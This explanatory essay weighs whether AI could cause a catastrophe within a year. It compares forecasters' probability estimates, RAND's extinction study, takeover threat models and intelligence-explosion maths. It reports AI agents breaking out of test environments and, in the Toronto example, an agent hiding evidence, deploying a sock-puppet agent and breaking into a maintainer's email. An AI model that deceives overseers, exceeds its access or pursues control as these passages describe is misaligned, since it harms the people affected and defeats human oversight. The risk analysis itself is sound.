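# Could AI Cause a Catastrophe Within a Year? Physical Possibility, Probability and Policy

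## What does it mean to say that an AI catastrophe within a year cannot be ruled out?

An AI catastrophe is a very large loss that artificial intelligence causes or helps to cause. People might cause one by using AI as a weapon, or AI systems might cause one by acting in ways that nobody intended and nobody manages to stop. Definitions differ on how large the loss must be. A California statute sets the threshold at just over fifty people killed or seriously injured, while some researchers mean the death of every human being. Researchers long discussed the danger as distant, but in the autumn of 2026 several people who work at the leading AI companies, or help to oversee them, said that a catastrophe could come within years, and one of them estimated the probability of one in the next twelve months.

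Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the maker of ChatGPT, in September 2026. On joining, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. All things considered, he put the probability at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He added that these numbers were subjective judgments, not the output of a precise model, as Dellinger (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*. Irreversible loss of control here means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future, whether or not anyone has died.

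A day earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival and the maker of the Claude models. He had spent three years training models at the two companies, and he wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at almost everything. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) restates his argument, which was about conduct. He did not call the safety work at either company fake, but he thought it inadequate for the pressure it is under. In his account, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He gave no probability of catastrophe, and the nearest he came to a date, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), was a warning that some people in the field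 believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His personal estimate of the probability was more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

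Two months later Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series on AI safety hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. In his opening he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (transcribed in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A few days after the lectures he gave a new one-year figure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Around the same time Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, published a higher one.

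| Who and when | Event | Horizon | Chance given | Condition stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% | None ("all things considered") |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Death of all humans | 10 years | More than 10% | None |
| Christiano, lecture, November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | "High"; about a coin flip | The coin flip assumes development as fast as possible |
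| Christiano, podcast, November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Significantly more than 10% if developers do not slow down |
| Christiano, same podcast | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | About 1 in 3 | No slowdown |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Normal life ends for the person addressed, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | 1 year | Maybe 20% | None |

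Such figures are mostly answers to different questions, though newspapers tend to print them side by side. Hubinger's 10% and Christiano's 4%, for example, differ in both the event and the period they cover. Extinction is less likely than loss of control over the same period, because people can lose control and survive. But an event is more likely over ten years than over one. These differences have opposite effects, so the two men might agree completely or disagree widely. To find out, one would have to convert both figures into yearly rates, which requires an assumption about how the risk is distributed over the decade.

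Christiano's own figures are easier to compare, because a takeover as he defines it is very nearly an irreversible loss of control. In September he put the risk at 15% within three years, and in November he called the risk over the same period "high". He had probably changed both his estimate and his way of describing it. A 15% chance of a plane crash would be very high, so he may have chosen the word because of the stakes. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano had new evidence in mind, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

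The size of the change is less clear than Constantin's headline suggests. In the transcript published in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the one-year danger looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A 4% risk also fits that description if we compare ratios, because 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. His phrase is therefore consistent with a risk that has more than doubled since September or one that has hardly changed.

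### Agents and misalignment

All of these claims assume AI that acts, usually called an AI agent. Developers build an agent by connecting a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and running it in a loop. The model receives a task, chooses an action, gets the result back as new input and chooses the next action, until it finishes or someone stops it. Bad advice from a chatbot causes harm only if a person follows it, but an agent with the right access can do harm directly, at any hour, and its operator can run many copies at once. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models under test had broken out of their testing environments and entered real computer systems without permission.

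Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers or users intended. A misaligned system need not be incompetent, malicious or conscious, and it is a problem because it may be very good at pursuing the wrong goals. The usual explanation starts with how models are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Christiano helped invent, people rate a model's answers and the training process adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. A model that has learned to be helpful will score well, but so will one that has learned only to look helpful, and a developer cannot tell them apart from the scores alone.

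Christiano's example in Toronto illustrates both ideas. As *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) retells it, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a Claude agent a challenge during a safety evaluation. To meet the challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain software, and encountered a human maintainer there. It hid the evidence, then set up a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email. Nobody had asked it to do any of this. The episode is good evidence that a present-day agent will deceive people who stand between it and a task, but much weaker evidence that such an agent has ambitions beyond the task. A takeover would seem to need something like those ambitions, or a task so large that controlling people becomes a useful step towards it.

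An AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without being misaligned. An AI that obediently gives a terrorist working advice on a biological weapon is aligned in the narrow sense that it does what its user wants. Only some thresholds for catastrophe include such a case.

### A ladder of thresholds

Four thresholds cover most of what people mean by "catastrophe". The lowest is set by law. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to assess and report "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful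 human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The figure of 50 is arbitrary. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a much higher threshold: more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) charts some of the answers. For 2025 to 2030, on the present course, the highest estimate for any type of risk was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. That is not a one-in-five chance of a million deaths, because the financial losses alone would meet the threshold. The survey's two figures work out at $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million per casualty for California's. The survey's financial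 threshold is therefore far easier to reach than its death threshold (a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion), and an expert could give a high probability while expecting hardly anyone to die.

Irreversible loss of control comes next, and extinction is at the top. This order is rough, because a man-made pandemic could kill millions without reducing people's control over their computers, and a takeover could begin without killing anyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he counts a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if they do not. The probability of a takeover that kills many people should therefore be lower than his 4%.

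The phrase "loss of control" can mislead because people use it for both the least and the most serious events. California's statute refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which can be temporary and end when an engineer shuts the model down. This summer's break-outs were losses of control in that sense. The companies responded by pausing some of their tests and adding monitoring, which means they could still correct and stop their systems.

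Suppose someone claims that within a year an AI agent will carry out a catastrophic cyberattack without human supervision. This is quite plausible if "catastrophic" means meeting California's threshold. Agents have already entered company systems without authorization, and the statute counts damage to intangible as well as physical property, so only the amount of damage has fallen short. A million deaths is less plausible, because the attack would have to cut off things people need to stay alive, over a wide area, for longer than repairs take. To cause an irreversible loss of control, it would have to leave people permanently unable to regain the affected systems by any means, including cutting their power. A cyberattack on its own is an implausible route to extinction, since humanity survived without computers until the twentieth century, so someone who expects extinction within a year needs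 to identify a mechanism beyond hacking.

Shlegeris's 20% covers several rungs. His event includes the death or enslavement of the person he is addressing, but also the release of biological weapons and the outbreak of major wars, so long as AI misalignment causes them. Much of that could happen without a takeover. The two numbers therefore don't establish that he is more pessimistic than Christiano, though he may well be.

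### Possible, probable and deeply uncertain

Something is physically possible when it is consistent with the laws of nature and with the matter, energy and time available. A short deadline can therefore make something impossible that would be possible with more time. For example, people could build a thousand factories, but not by next Friday. Whether something is physically possible does not depend on what anyone knows.

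Something is epistemically possible when what we know does not exclude it, and this is the ordinary sense of "it cannot be ruled out". Something can be epistemically possible without being physically possible, and the reverse. An engineer who has not yet done her calculations may say that a bridge might carry a certain load, when the strength of the steel makes that impossible. Snow in Toronto yesterday was physically possible, but a person who spent the day there in sunshine can rule it out. On the usual reading, to say that an AI catastrophe within a year cannot be ruled out is to make a claim about what we know. It is a modest claim, and it is easier to defend when we know less, because we can then exclude less.

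An event that nobody can rule out might have a probability of one in three or one in a trillion. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%), and in these debates it expresses how strongly someone believes that an event will happen, since there are no past AI takeovers from which to count a frequency. Christiano's 4% is the chance of drawing the one marked ticket from a box of twenty-five. He made claims about both possibility and probability in the same interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that AI able to overthrow the government within three, six or twelve months is "plausible enough" to make finding out an urgent priority. This claim about possibility supports an inquiry, but only a probability, such as his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, can be used in calculations.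 Both claims concern what AI could do, not whether it will overthrow anyone. His figure for takeover is lower because further things would have to go wrong.

The horizon is the period a claim covers, starting on the day someone makes it. Christiano's 4% covers the year to September 2027. Overlooking the horizon can make compatible claims seem to conflict. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, for instance, found that the systems then available could not cause humanity to lose control, and Scribner lists what AI would have to get much better at before it could, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. A person could accept the report's finding as of the day it appeared and also accept Christiano's 4%, because his estimate is about systems that developers may build in the months after he made it.

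Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. All three are disputed for AI catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Researchers disagree about the mechanism, especially how far AI can speed up the research that improves AI. They also disagree about how bad some outcomes would be, such as a bloodless takeover. In August 2026, Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports, he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". These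 statements are consistent, because a wild guess can be as reasonable as any other guess available.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, whereas the public hears something like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance of disaster. Hubinger's 10% is less reliable than an aircraft maker's figure would be, because it rests on judgment rather than on tests and a long record of flights. The true risk may be far lower or far higher.

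### What a claim has to state

To judge a claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, we need to know the event, the threshold at which it counts as a catastrophe, the time horizon, the conditions assumed and the evidence offered. "AI could kill us all soon" specifies only the event and the threshold.

Christiano's September statement does much better, though not perfectly. The event is loss of control and the threshold is irreversibility. This threshold is clearly defined but hard to apply, because people may need years to learn that a loss was permanent, and honest observers could disagree at the end of a bad year about whether the event had happened. The horizon is explicit. The words "all things considered" set the conditions, since such an estimate already includes a guess about how companies and governments will respond. An official who took 4% as the risk without any response, and then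 subtracted the benefits of a response, would count those benefits twice. As evidence, Christiano offered a causal argument about the automation of AI research and some recent incidents of misbehaviour, and he used his own judgment to turn them into a number.

Hubinger's post states the event, the threshold and the horizon clearly in two short sentences, but it gives no conditions, and its evidence is mostly his professional position. The post doesn't make clear whether his figure assumes that the companies keep racing. If it does, a slowdown might bring the risk well below 10%. If the figure already allows for a slowdown, the risk without one is higher than his figure.

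## Is there a physical reason why AI could not kill most or all people?

If we knew of a law of nature, or a shortage of matter or energy, that prevented AI from killing everyone, the right probability for extinction by AI would be zero over any period of time. Hubinger's 10% would be wrong, whatever conditions he had in mind. We therefore look for such a barrier before discussing deadlines, and assume for now that an AI has as much time as it needs.

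In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. The report found many practical barriers to AI causing human extinction, but no physical barrier that blocks every route.

### RAND's search for a scenario

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's article in Scientific American, describes the project. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to refute it by working out how an AI might exploit three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to the species: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an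 AI could succeed, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as success unless everyone died.

With this design, one good scenario refutes the hypothesis without anyone having to estimate a probability. That suited the team, which doubted the value of extinction forecasts for policymakers. But a failed search would prove very little, since the team might have overlooked a route. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a merely plausible scenario is not enough.

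Humanity fared best in the nuclear case. Nine countries own more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI somehow launched them all, Vermeer expects some people to survive. People live too far apart for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

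The comparison with the asteroid is the weakest of these reasons. We can infer from it that a nuclear winter, the cooling that follows when smoke blocks sunlight, would be milder than an event that wiped out about three quarters of all species, but not how mild a winter must be for people to survive it.

Some experts are less reassured about famine. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* examined 17 threats to health this century and gave only two of them "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. The commission thought both improbable. Its view of nuclear war may differ only slightly from RAND's, because "potential" is compatible with a tiny chance, and Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "most likely"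 not cause extinction. Some climate modellers estimate that a full war between the United States and Russia would kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger. That is most of humanity, though about three billion people would survive.

Disease worried the RAND team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 people alive, a disease would have to spare no more than one person in 1.6 million. Even so, the team thought the main obstacle was reaching everyone, rather than making the disease lethal enough. Communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, and an AI would have to find them and infect them or kill them in some other way. If one person in a thousand stayed isolated, about eight million people would live, however deadly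 the disease.

RAND's team could not determine whether engineered disease presents a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. This leaves open whether engineered disease could physically cause human extinction.

The climate route comes closer to settling the question. Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual production of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND's report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It was only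 a potential falsification because the team could not see what AI would contribute. In principle, a human government could do the same thing.

The comparison with plastic shows that existing kinds of industry could produce the quantity required, so no shortage of matter or energy would prevent it. But nobody could hide an industry as large as plastics. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a similar scale, evade international monitoring, and conceal both the purpose of the work and the warming that followed. People would notice and stop it. This barrier is formidable, but it depends on what people do rather than on a law of nature.

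The team also admits that a capable adversary might combine several methods. A weapon that could not cause extinction by itself might do so after something else had already reduced the population. The survivors of one disaster would have fewer doctors, less stored food and less ability to withstand the next, even a natural one. Studying each method separately therefore probably makes extinction look harder than it is.

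### Are the four capabilities necessary?

From the three scenarios the RAND team drew four capabilities that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles;
- the ability to get people to help, by persuasion or deception, and to avoid detection for long enough;
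- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development but thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. If all four are necessary, we would need to deny an AI only one of them to stay safe, so we should check whether they are.

An AI may not need extinction as an objective in order to cause it. Alongside disease and nuclear war, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) includes a thought experiment that RAND did not study, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Everyone dies as a side effect of the AI taking materials and space, not because it aims to harm people. Humans have exterminated many species in roughly this way, usually by clearing their habitat. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*,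 Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally that AI could cause extinction without any explicit intention to do harm.

RAND's conclusion that human extinction would require an actor to seek it holds for the scenarios it examined. In those scenarios, people resist, hide and adapt, so something has to keep pursuing them after the initial disaster. A process not aimed at killing people would normally stop before killing everyone. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that remakes the whole environment for some other purpose and has the power to continue. The "actor" in RAND's conclusion also need not be the AI, since it could be a person who uses an obedient AI.

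An AI would certainly need some control over physical systems to kill people, since information alone can't, but that control could be indirect. In its discussion of pathogens, RAND accepts that an AI could act through human assistants instead of robots. Robots would make the AI less dependent on people. Researchers at RAND have warned separately that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from becoming the bodies of hostile AI systems, though they also think existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the danger.

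*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the US government's senior national security advisers during a robot insurgency. In the scenario, the AI controlled water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. The exercise can show how officials might respond to such a situation, but it is not evidence that an AI could bring one about, because the designers assumed that it could.

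Human help and concealment are separate capabilities, and an AI would need them in different circumstances. An AI with enough robots would need no human help, and an AI working for a terrorist group would have helpers without deceiving anyone. The agent that broke into a software maintainer's email showed that current systems already have some ability to deceive, but hiding a chemical industry would be much harder than fooling one maintainer. An AI would need concealment only while people could still intervene.

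The remaining barrier is that the AI would have to survive without human upkeep. This looks like the strongest barrier at present, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and technicians, and a pandemic that killed the technicians would soon shut the AI down as well. In RAND's account of disease, the AI has to keep running after society collapses so that it can kill the people left in isolated communities. An AI that used greenhouse gases could stop working the day it had released enough of them, because they persist for centuries and would go on warming the planet. An AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to wait until it could maintain itself, but that reason would not apply to one that was indifferent to its own survival or was carrying out the wishes of a human fanatic.

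So none of the four is necessary in every case, at least as RAND defines them. RAND has shown only that an AI needs most of them if it tries to kill everyone while people are still free to resist.

### What if the AI already has control?

Soon after RAND's study came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works on the danger of human extinction, objected that RAND's team had asked the wrong question. It said the team had given no reason why a very advanced AI should limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. It also argued that people who seize power seldom try to kill everyone they mean to rule. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could decide later what to do with it,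 with no deadline and by any means it liked.

This argument makes RAND's findings much less reassuring. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to an AI that has to act before people shut it down, but a much smaller one to an AI that nobody can shut down, because a community that can hide for a year probably can't stay hidden for a thousand. Such an AI also wouldn't need to conceal what it was doing, and it would have time to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of any material. Estimates of how many people would survive a single weapon are therefore of little use in assessing this case.

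But Rotterdam does not show that control is easy to gain. The Dutch surrendered after the bombing because a German army was already in their country and could destroy more cities, not because one person in 8,000 had died. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, about one in every 1,200 worldwide, and no government surrendered. The Dutch loss of control was also not irreversible, since the Netherlands was freed five years later by countries that were still able to fight. If an AI controlled the whole world, no outside country could come to the rescue.

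Defenders of the Observatory's argument therefore don't have to explain how an AI could reach the last village, but they do have to explain how it would take control from people who own the data centres, can cut the power and have armies. An AI trying to take over would still need two of RAND's four capabilities: some control over physical systems, and human help and concealment until resistance became useless. It would not need a wish to exterminate anyone. It would also not need to survive without human maintenance, because it could make the people it ruled do that work. That would give it a practical reason to keep them alive, at least until machines could replace them.

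A superintelligence might find a way to take over that we cannot imagine, but it would still have to work with the same matter and energy as everyone else, and it would start with whatever access people had given it. The possibility of an unknown method is a fair reason not to declare a takeover impossible, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect one.

### From a first failure to a permanent outcome

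Sienicki and Sienicki break such a story into a chain of events and insist that each step needs its own evidence. First, AI starts or assists a hazardous process, the process has real effects, and the effects spread widely. Attempts to stop them then fail, and the damage reaches the scale of civilization. Finally, the survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need, and the loss becomes permanent. Proof that an AI can break into a power company's computers, for instance, supports only the beginning of the chain.

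For such a break-in to kill most people, the damage would have to spread. Electricity supports communications, and communications support deliveries of food and medicine. If the telephones fail, repair crews cannot coordinate, and the power stays off for longer. A local failure can grow in this way, and switching off the AI then would not restore power. But backup generators, manual controls and alternative suppliers can interrupt the process at many points. Even if they all failed across a whole continent, that would not explain how people elsewhere would die.

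The two authors also list the safeguards that would have to fail if the cause were a misaligned AI. Its developers would have to fail to align it, and either their tests would have to miss the danger or managers would have to ignore the results. The limits on its access would have to be too weak, governments and companies would have to let the work continue, and people would have to intervene too late. The survivors would then have to be unable to recover. A long list like this can give false reassurance, because the failures are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, and each of the six safeguards had a one in ten chance of failing, all six would fail only one time in a million. But an AI that deceives its testers may also deceive the officials who rely on the tests, and a disaster that disrupts communications would weaken both the emergency response and the recovery.

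Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, which is close to what Christiano and others mean by irreversible loss of control. They express the total probability of reaching at least one of them as follows:

P(permanent loss) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without C)

Here C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and Q is the probability that, if C happens, humanity avoids all three endpoints. Suppose C means a billion deaths and has a probability of 10%, and Q is 95%. The first term is then 0.5%. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of losing control for good without such a disaster. The total is 2.5%, and most of it comes from the second term. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who considers only weapons and death tolls could miss most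 of the risk. Without anyone dying, people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they no longer knew how to take the decisions back.

### Why a million deaths needs so much less

A million deaths is about one person in 8,000. The 99.99% lethal pathogen would kill more than 8,000 times that many and still fall short of extinction. Most of the obstacles RAND's team found apply to causing extinction, not to killing a million people.

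Unlike causing extinction, killing a million people would not require an AI to defeat every refuge on Earth, including isolated communities, prevent anyone from rebuilding, or survive the disaster itself. Only the first few steps of the chain would have to succeed, as long as the effects spread far enough before anyone contained them. People could supply the motive and most of the physical work, as when an obedient AI helps a terrorist with a biological weapon. The terrorist would still need materials, skill and luck, and would still have to avoid the police, but the police would have to stop every such attempt.

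Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference best, because RAND's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with them. According to the passages in The Sociable, the team considered three ways AI might lead to their use. A government might deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions. An AI might mislead the people who have authority to launch, with false political information or false technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control of weapons through computer networks if safeguards had become weak. The second way requires only that leaders believe something false at the wrong moment, since they already have the missiles and the authority to launch them. A few large cities contain enough people to pass the threshold. However, nuclear states have decades of practice at distrusting false alarms.

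The kind of evidence available also differs. We know that a single disaster can kill a million people because it has happened many times. The influenza of 1918 killed at least 1% of the world's population without any help from technology. So the only open question at this threshold is whether AI could contribute decisively to such a disaster, and it would be strange if physics prevented that. Human extinction has never happened, so we have to rely on estimates like Vermeer's, which are much easier to get wrong.

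### Which thresholds remain physically possible

AI could clearly kill or seriously injure just over fifty people, which is California's threshold, or kill a million. The death of most people is also physically possible. A sufficiently lethal and contagious disease could cause it, and so could a nuclear famine if the more pessimistic climate models are right. RAND's study does not count against this, because it tested for extinction, and a scenario failed that test if a few thousand people survived.

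RAND's climate scenario gives a fairly good reason to think that enough matter and energy exist to cause human extinction, though the estimate behind it might be wrong, and RAND did not establish how an AI would carry the scenario out. An AI would also need abilities that no present system has shown. But no known law of nature limits planning, persuasion or engineering to living things. Human brains are physical objects and can do all three. If people could build and run the factories the scenario requires, machines could in principle do so too.

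Irreversible loss of control is harder to assess, because it is harder to say what would make it permanent. Death is permanent, but an AI that ruled living people would have to maintain its control through every breakdown, error and revolt. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly point out that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. But no physical law guarantees that people will stay in control of machines more capable than they are.

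The remaining barriers are practical. An AI would have to obtain access and helpers, build or take over machinery, avoid discovery and overcome any human resistance, all of which would take time.

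## Could it happen within twelve months?

Christiano's 4% rests on a series of developments that he set out when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Each takes time, so we can check whether they would all fit within a year. First, AI systems become able to do all the work of AI research. They then build better successors, faster and faster, despite diminishing returns and limited computing power. Within six months of full automation, they could make more progress in algorithms than people have made since 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano believes this would produce superintelligence. Because companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, the superintelligence might try to take control from people.

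Researchers call the middle of this series an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in 1965, thought that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would "unquestionably" set one off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that it might not, because new ideas may become too hard to find or the machines may run short of something they need.

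### When could AI do all the research?

Christiano cited an OpenAI forecast that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate ranged from several months to several years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared the same month, sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which fits the forecast. The company says it has already built a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

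Companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets, but people outside OpenAI forecast similar dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, while a colleague at his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, moved to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. This falls short of fully automating research, which also involves choosing what to work on. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided.

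All these dates are more than a year away. They are targets or mid-range guesses, so full automation could come earlier. But for a catastrophe to happen within twelve months in the way Christiano describes, full automation would have to come near the fast end of his range and well ahead of OpenAI's schedule.

### How fast would the loop run?

Once AI can do a researcher's job, a company can run many copies of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Hinton and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure might be ten times higher or lower, but the leading companies now employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models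 read and write) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task that would take a human expert a working day.

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. The result depends on the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, growth in the automated workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the work, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. These values suggest an explosion, but not firmly, because in two of the three areas the range of plausible values extends below 1, in one case to 0.38.

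Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable with a simple equation:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, λ measures how much extra researchers add, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, r is λ divided by β, and c is a constant. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A doubling now takes about 4.5 months. If full automation starts from that pace, progress becomes ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months.

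This is too slow for Christiano's timetable. Algorithms have improved roughly threefold a year, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, so the nine years since the transformer amount to about 14 doublings. By the same equation, those would take about 18 months, not six. But the equation starts from today's pace, and research might be going much faster by the time the last human researcher became unnecessary. If it were three times as fast, the 14 doublings would take about six months. Christiano's timetable therefore requires either a head start of this kind or a stronger feedback loop than the central estimates suggest, and neither is far-fetched.

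The equation also breaks down over longer periods, since it predicts infinitely many doublings within about 19 months. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it omits the generation time, which is the time between an AI system and the successor it helps to build. Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A large training run can now take three months or more, which leaves room for two generations in six months. Companies can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far this can go. An explosion could still be harmful even if progress never becomes infinite, because growth could still be faster than exponential and two very large jumps might be enough.

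### Adding up the shortest version

Suppose "several months" means four. AI research would become fully automated at the end of month four, and six months of explosive progress would end with month ten. AI systems would then have two months to gain control that people cannot take back. An extra three-month training run would push this timeline past twelve months. If full automation takes 18 months, as OpenAI forecast, the explosive progress would not begin within the year.

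The stages could overlap, so this is not a strict minimum. AI speeds up research before fully automating it, and a system might be able to take control before it was better than people at everything. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that to become very dangerous an AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities.

The motive for a takeover need not take up any of the twelve months. Christiano worries that an agent trained to get as much reward as it can may acquire goals that went along with reward in training, and that power, resources and freedom from supervision would help with almost any of them. If training produces such goals, the system has them as soon as it is ready to use. Pachocki describes a related danger, that a model may begin with thoughts that seem well aligned, but enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to bend those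 thoughts to suit the objective. He adds that OpenAI is gradually losing its ability to catch such things by reading a model's written reasoning. But he also says that GPT-6 Astra, the company's model of September 2026, is significantly better aligned than the one before it. Christiano's last step may therefore never happen, though it would be quick if it did.

### What can AI systems do now?

The most popular measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. The length used to double every seven months, but since 2024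 it has doubled about every three. If that pace held for another year, 16 hours would become about 256, or roughly six weeks of full-time work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar change: the best score on an index that combines many tests has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

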